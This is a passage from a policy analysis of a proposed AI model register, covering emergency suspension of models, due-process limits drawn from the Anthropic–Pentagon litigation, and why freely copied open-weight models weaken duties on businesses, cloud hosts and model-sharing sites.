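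If stopping the model costs each of 10,000 businesses $1,000 a day, a suspension costs $10 million a day. Officials should then suspend the model as soon as they think the danger is more likely real than not. The threshold is much lower for a catastrophe. If the model might help somebody carry out an attack costing $10 billion, a day's suspension is worth the cost even if the chance of that attack on that day is only one in a thousand, so officials should not wait for proof.

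Barring buyers from a model is meant for cases where the developer denies the problem, is in a country whose courts ignore foreign orders, or has gone bankrupt. A cooperative developer can shut down its own service faster than a government could act through a register. A bar could also reach companies that run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't switch it off. In such cases, advance notice might make things worse by revealing to attackers which flaw to exploit before customers have stopped using the model.

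Officials may also know things they can't publish. The D.C. Circuit gave great weight to this kind of argument in April, when it refused to lift the Pentagon's ban during the lawsuit. It thought keeping judges out of the military's choice of vital technology during a war mattered more than one company's limited financial loss. Lin accepted that urgency can justify acting before giving notice, as when the government freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it, but she found no such urgency in this case.

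Pesticide law shows that an emergency power can be used sparingly. The EPA can suspend a pesticide immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. In August 2024 it issued its first such order in almost 40 years, suspending the weedkiller DCPA because of the risk to unborn babies. The agency had spent years trying to get safety data from the manufacturer, which shows that officials can also be too slow.

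### Safeguards that work within hours

The Anthropic case shows that procedural safeguards may not slow officials down. Section 3252 required the secretary to consult procurement officials, conclude in writing that no milder measure would be enough, and explain the decision to Congress. Hegseth announced the decision first, and the paperwork followed within days. Anthropic saw the reasoning only after it had sued.

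Lin cites a 1971 Supreme Court decision about a Wisconsin law that let officials post the names of "excessive" drinkers and forbade others to sell them alcohol. Like a buyer duty, the law had the state list somebody and required third parties to refuse to deal with them. The Court held that such a listing triggers a right to due process. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning to Hesai, a company that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Unless there is a particular need for urgency, the government has to give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow at least a written reply. But the D.C. Circuit left Hesai's label in place while the government corrected its procedure, so even a developer that won such a case might stay off the register for months.

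A time limit on suspensions would help more than a right to sue. Anthropic waited 27 days for its first injunction. Officials could instead suspend a model on their own authority for, say, 72 hours, after which its registry entry would return automatically unless a judge extended the suspension. The judge could see secret evidence in private. Officials could easily meet that deadline in a real emergency, and they would have to defend a suspension motivated by a grudge just as quickly.

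The law should also require officials to publish the exact scope of a suspension when they announce it. In the Anthropic case, the post frightened contractors weeks before government lawyers explained in court what those contractors could still do. A suspension could also be partial, banning new customers or stopping the model from running code while letting a hospital keep using it to summarise notes.

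Customers with critical systems could get a longer deadline if they took precautions in the meantime, much as the Pentagon did with Claude. The register's software would then have to distinguish between customers when they checked a model. Companies could prepare by keeping a second registered model tested and ready. Large banks can probably afford that, but small firms would more likely wait for their software vendors to switch.

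## Can the rule hold when model weights are free to copy?

Suspending a model's registration stops its use only where somebody checks the register, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model without checking. A duty on businesses to use only registered models can probably keep an unregistered open-weight model out of banks, large cloud services and much commercial software, but it would do little to stop a small firm from running one on its own server and nothing to stop a criminal from using one.

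### How an unregistered model reaches a business

Suppose a foreign laboratory trains a model called Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the main threshold in the 2024 register design. It publishes Heron's 400 billion weights without registering. It sells nothing in the country, so a duty on buyers costs it nothing. The rest takes no conspiracy:

1. A volunteer trains Heron further on court decisions and calls the result LexAssist.
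2. Somebody compresses LexAssist. At 16 bits per weight it takes up 800 GB, and at 4 bits it takes up 200 GB, which fits on one well-equipped server.
3. Other people copy the smaller file to their own accounts and to other sites.
4. A law firm downloads it because it answers legal questions well, and runs it in the office.

By then, the firm may never have heard of Heron, and it has no supplier to give a guarantee, no invoice, and no traffic that an outsider could test.

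The laboratory can't undo this. McKernon and colleagues point out that a company that finds a danger in a closed model can deny access until it has fixed the problem, but an open model has no single point of access to close. Officials could use a provenance test to link LexAssist to Heron, but only if they knew that LexAssist existed. Labels are of limited help. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) traces derivative models through a Hugging Face tag that names the parent, but an uploader can omit the tag.

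Many real developers of open-weight models sell something, so they have more to lose than Heron's. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Moonshot still planned to publish the weights so that others could host the model. A company with that many paying customers might well register to keep them.

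But less money is at stake than with closed models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* puts open models at 20 per cent of usage, measured in tokens, but only 4 per cent of revenue. Open models therefore bring in about a sixth as much revenue per token as closed models, and some of that goes to hosts rather than developers.

### How much copying there is

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Chinese models had 1.15 billion of these downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. In February, 70 per cent of new derivative models were built from a Chinese one. Most of this copying therefore starts with developers whom an American or European government would struggle to fine. A duty on buyers is meant to handle this situation.

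The number of copies is also growing fast. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. By the end of November the figure was above 170,000, according to ifeng's *Hugging Face's Latest Report: Chinese Models Lead Global Open-Source AI* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, people published about 220 new Qwen derivatives a day in between. Hugging Face also found that independent developers, many of whom compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models, accounted for 39 per cent of downloads in 2025, up from 17 per cent before 2022. Some of these developers are individuals, with no company for an official to contact.

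A register office wouldn't have to watch every model. Wallstreetcn's *In the Past Seven Months, American Open Models Have Copied China's Homework* (2026) reports that by summer the site held nearly three million models, but 1.5 per cent of them, roughly 44,000, accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. Models with more than 100 billion weights, the kind most likely to exceed a threshold, made up only 1 per cent of downloads of models whose size is known. But download counts can understate how much large models are used. A large company may download a model once and use it for years, and Lambert and Brand warn that such a deployment can count as a single download, while automated software fetches small models over and over.

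Figures on business use also leave out the requests a company sends to a model on its own computers, because nobody outside the company can count them. Long Yue's *Chinese Open Models Reach 41 Per Cent of Downloads, Overtaking America's* reports that half of the Fortune 500 run private or open models on Hugging Face, and that in June 2026 open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests that passed through Vercel, an American company that hosts web applications.

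Companies often can't tell which AI models their staff use. In a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57 per cent of employees admitted hiding their use of AI and presenting its work as their own. A company could check every model it buys and still have staff pasting customers' letters into an unregistered chatbot. The law would have to say whether that counts as the company's use. It seems fair to hold the company responsible if it knew, or if it had taken no steps to prevent it, such as blocking the best-known unregistered services.

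### Are open models still too small to matter?

In February 2026, Hadfield treated open models as too small to count as frontier models, but that no longer holds. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but outside estimates usually put it below 2 trillion weights.

Performance is a better guide than size to how far open models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) matches each open model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on a set of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Kimi was still the best open model on 3 December, by which time the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American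 open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months. The gap isn't obviously closing. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Closed developers may also have better unreleased models. Still, an ability that appears in a closed model in spring can be free to download by late summer.

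It is less clear that these models would have to register. The 2023 commentary by Hadfield and her co-authors was aimed at models near or slightly above GPT-4's capabilities, which the leading open models far exceed. The 2024 design relies mostly on size, and one of its conditions is 10^12 *active* weights, meaning those a model uses for each word. Large models now typically use only a small share of their weights at a time. Raschka's label for Ergo indicates about 1.1 trillion weights, of which 55 billion are active, roughly a twentieth of the threshold. Ergo could still qualify through the computing power used to train it, but developers often keep that figure private.

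If a legislature copied the 2024 numbers, a model a few months behind the leaders might therefore not have to register, and its buyers would have nothing to check. Hadfield expected that smaller models might one day need regulating. Smaller open models probably do already, and the law would need a threshold based on test scores as well as size. Officials can at least download an open model and measure its scores themselves.

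### One model, four users

Heron is above the thresholds, so a buyer duty that covers internal use would apply to any business that runs it. How much it changes depends on who is using the model:

| User | How it uses Heron | What the duty changes | Who might notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Through a large cloud host | The bank refuses it, and the host has a reason to drop it | The host, internal auditors, the bank's supervisor |
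| Software vendor | Inside its own product | Customers demand a guarantee, and lying becomes risky | Customers, rivals, its own staff |
| Five-person law firm | On its own server | Very little | Almost nobody |
| Criminal | On rented or stolen computers | Nothing | Police, after the crime |

The duty has the most effect at the bank, which could otherwise pick Heron from its host's catalogue because it was cheap. Under the duty, the bank's compliance staff would find no entry for Heron in the register and reject it. A host with many such customers would rather press the laboratory to register Heron than keep offering a model they can't use. An engineer at the bank could still get around the duty, because cloud hosts also rent out computers with no model installed. The engineer could load Heron onto one, and the bill would show only hours of computing. But supervisors expect banks to keep an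 inventory of their models, and an engineer who left one off would risk their career to save the bank some money.

The *vendor* builds LexAssist into contract-review software and sells it to 400 customers for $10,000 a year each, or $4 million in total. Using free weights instead of a registered developer's API saves it $300,000 a year. If only the vendor faced a fine, set at 4 per cent of turnover, it would risk $160,000, so even certain detection would not deter it. But the duty also applies to its customers. If half of them left after the violation was exposed, the vendor would lose $2 million of sales and, at a 50 per cent profit margin, $1 million of profit on top of the fine. It would then do better to use a registered model if the yearly chance of exposure was above about 26 per cent.

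The chance of discovery varies a lot. A developer found Kimi inside Cursor's product within hours, but Cursor is popular with people who know how to look. The model inside software for contract lawyers might go unnoticed for years.

The five-person law firm with a turnover of $800,000 would risk a $32,000 fine by running LexAssist on its own server, but it would save $6,000 a year in subscriptions. Officials would have to catch about one such firm in five every year to deter it, and they won't. A careful firm might look LexAssist up in the register anyway, find nothing, and reasonably conclude that the model was too small to need registering.

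Criminals will not consult a register. An October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Deleting a dangerous version would not help much either. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that after someone removes a model's safeguards, other people repackage that version 2.4 times on average, and the copies outlast the original.

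### Duties on cloud hosts

A host that sells access to a model chooses which model to offer, so it can check the register as easily as a shop can look up a pesticide. A legislature could forbid hosts to offer any unregistered model above the thresholds, whether or not the customer asks.

The rule works best for the largest models, because they are hard to run without a host. Even at 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up 1,500 GB. Storing it takes at least eight specialised chips with 192 GB of memory each, and running it takes more memory. Few five-person firms own that much hardware, so they would have to use a host or settle for a much smaller model, which the law probably wouldn't cover. For now, most undetected users are probably running models that don't need to be registered, though that will change if small models keep improving.

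Renting out bare computers is a different business, because the customer brings the model. The host would have to search its customers' files to find Heron, and even then the fingerprint of a compressed copy wouldn't match. Hospitals and banks would reasonably object to the search. A milder rule would require the host to ask any customer renting more than a certain number of chips which large models it runs, and to keep a record of the answers. This wouldn't stop a customer who lied, but officials could later punish the lie without having to prove what had been running.

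A company could also send its requests to a host in a country that has no register. The buyer duty would still apply, and the payments would appear in the company's accounts, leaving an auditor much more evidence than a download would.

### Duties on model-sharing sites

A site such as Hugging Face could refuse to host large unregistered models. It could check a model's size itself, because a program can count the weights in a file. But the file contains no record of how many operations went into training, so the site could apply only part of the 2024 test. It would block some large harmless models and miss small capable ones.

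Staff could manage the volume if software screened new repositories first. ifeng reports that users created about two million repositories on the site in the first ten months of 2026, including datasets and small applications, or about 6,600 a day. If the software flagged one in a hundred, staff would have about 66 cases a day to review.

Removing a model from a hosting site would have limited effect, because copies would already be on other sites, such as the Chinese site ModelScope, and people can send each other the files directly. Officials could also lose their best source of information on open models, since nearly every figure in this section depends on people publishing on one site that counts downloads. In the United States, the law that protected eBay might also protect that site.

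Labeling unregistered models may work better than blocking downloads. A hosting site would show "no registration found" beside any large model without a registry entry and still let people download it. A researcher could ignore the label, but a business that ignored it couldn't later claim that it hadn't known about the missing registration.

### Models that nobody registers

McKernon and colleagues would require the registrant to be a legally recognisable entity with a registered address. An informal group of volunteers may not meet that requirement, and a laboratory may have closed or may not answer letters. If a model went unregistered for these reasons, the buyer duty, read strictly, would permanently bar every business from using it, however harmless it was.

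The law could let anyone who wants to use such a model register it. A cloud host could file for Heron by counting the weights, describing the design, running tests and giving its own address. But it couldn't report how much computing power or what data the laboratory had used, or what the laboratory's own tests had found. The entry would lack much of what only a developer knows, which is the information the register exists to collect.

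Hosts would also be tempted to wait for each other to file. Suppose filing costs $150,000, mostly for tests, and five hosts each make $50,000 a year from Heron. None would pay the full cost while its four rivals benefited. The pesticide rules on sharing the cost of data suggest making later users pay the first one a share. Split equally, the cost would be $30,000 each, which every host would earn back in a little over seven months.

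A shell company might sponsor any model for a fee, much as the Texas dealers sold tags, so the law should accept only sponsors that run the model themselves and have something to lose. Sponsorship also gives laboratories even less reason to register their own models. Each sponsored entry should therefore state that the developer has disclosed nothing, and perhaps expire after a year.

Officials could also list an open model themselves. They can download Heron and test it for as long as they like, whereas with a closed model they depend on what the developer tells them.

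### Treating the seller as the provider

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models cover one version of this problem. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the second company counts as the model's provider. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, gives no rights to companies based in the EU.

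The rule would make the vendor of the contract software responsible for registering Heron, the model inside it, like a paint factory that imports its own pigment. The vendor couldn't supply the training figures, so it would probably choose a registered model instead, which is what the government wants. But a dishonest vendor that preferred Heron would go on calling it LexAssist. The rule also applies only to companies that put something on the market, so it wouldn't cover the bank and the law firm, which use Heron for their own work.

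### Internal use, audits and whistleblowers

A government could exempt internal use altogether, which is roughly what China does. Officials can't see internal use, and much of it is harmless. But a bank's internal use includes deciding who gets a loan. An exemption would also give companies a reason to run models themselves, since a company that couldn't lawfully buy access to Heron from a host could lawfully download and run it. Big companies would gain the most because they have the staff and chips to do that.

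Exempting small firms makes more sense. A legislature might excuse companies with fewer than 50 employees that work outside regulated industries. The rule would no longer cover most firms like the five-person one, but it was hardly reaching them, and the honest ones would avoid useless paperwork. A small law firm would arguably still be covered, since lawyers are regulated, and the bar association could pass on the warning.

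Auditors could ask larger companies for a list of their model files, with each file's fingerprint, and compare it with the companies' hardware purchases. A company that owned a rack of AI chips but listed no models would have to explain why. Provenance tests would also help, because the auditors would have the files.

Whistleblowers would also be most useful at big companies. The American Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. At the lower rate, a 4 per cent fine on a company with a turnover of $5 billion would earn an informant $20 million. The fine on the five-person firm would earn an informant $3,200, and the other four people could probably guess who had reported the firm.

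### The case for open models

Any of these repairs could go too far, and open models do a lot of good. Researchers rely on them because they can inspect the model and rerun the same version years later. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44 per cent of the 2026 research papers that used a single family of language models used an open-weight one, and 87 per cent of those that used several families included at least one. Chinese models accounted for about 60 per cent of the open-weight use in the single-family papers, so a duty that applied to universities could disrupt much ordinary science.

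Open models also keep prices down. ifeng reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, with a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, beat Claude Fable 5, which lists at $50, in a test of designing web pages. One narrow test proves little about the two models in general, but GLM-5.2 gives buyers who only need web pages a cheaper option and competes with Anthropic.

Some users want the weights themselves for privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone. Hugging Face makes a similar case for governments, which can adapt an open model to local data and run it on hardware inside the country. That also protects them if a supplier changes its terms, and from being caught in a political quarrel that doesn't involve them, as Anthropic's customers were in 2026. Open models can also help with defence. According to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan,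 2026), the July break-in at Hugging Face involved American models, and investigators used a Chinese one to study it.

Some of the most appealing examples would not have to be registered if the threshold were set anywhere near the frontier. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose sick cassava plants with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal.

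Critics worry about power as well as misuse. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, who co-wrote the argument for regulating companies rather than models and now works at OpenAI, as warning that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI sells access to closed models, so he has an interest, but if open models earn only 4 per cent of the revenue, it isn't obvious who will pay to train the next ones. McKernon and colleagues found no consensus among experts on whether open models should face heavier or lighter rules than closed ones, but they lean towards heavier rules because nobody can recall a published model.

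### Exemptions and free speech

The European Union's AI Act already has lighter rules for open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a licence letting anyone use, change and share the model doesn't have to write technical documentation for officials or for companies that build on it. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so developers of the largest open models must notify the Commission, as developers of the largest closed models do.

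A buyer duty could copy that boundary. It couldn't also exempt large open models, because developers could then avoid registering by publishing their weights, and the register would encourage the kind of release that is hardest to control.

Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The First Amendment might have blocked such a ban. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, in a case about a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Weights fit the second case better, because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads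 and people publish them so that computers can run them. But researchers also study weights to learn how models work, and no one can be sure how a court would rule.

The duty on businesses to use only registered models is easier to defend in court than the duty on developers to register before publishing weights, which looks more like a rule about speech. The duty on businesses would leave the laboratory and the volunteers free to publish Heron and LexAssist, and would restrict only a company that ran them to review contracts. If a court struck down the duty on developers, the duty on businesses might survive, and developers who wanted business customers would still have a reason to register.

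### What copying defeats

The register is meant to inform governments about advanced models, and its off-switch is meant to stop people from using dangerous ones. Copying weakens the off-switch much more than it limits what governments learn.

If Heron's laboratory registers, the entry describes every exact copy of Heron and most of what a compressed copy can do. Officials keep that knowledge whatever volunteers do later. If the laboratory doesn't register, officials can still test the published weights, though they won't learn about the training data or the laboratory's own tests. They will know less about altered copies, and very little about who is using them.

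The rule would do less to prevent misuse. Once copies have spread, removing Heron from the register would get it out of the bank within days, but the criminal's copy would be as useful as before. Even suspending a closed model would have a limited effect. If officials suspended one in March because it was too good at breaking into computers, an open model might match it by June or July, and officials could not recall the copies of that one.

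Those months could still be valuable if officials used them to warn software makers and hospitals about what was coming. Informing governments can therefore help with safety even for models that anyone can copy. But officials would need to know about an open model before its weights are public, and the 2024 design sets no minimum period between registration and release, so a developer could do both on the same day. A 30-day wait would give officials time to run tests and warn the likely victims, but it would also be a government-imposed delay on publication, the part of the scheme that American courts would be most likely to strike down.
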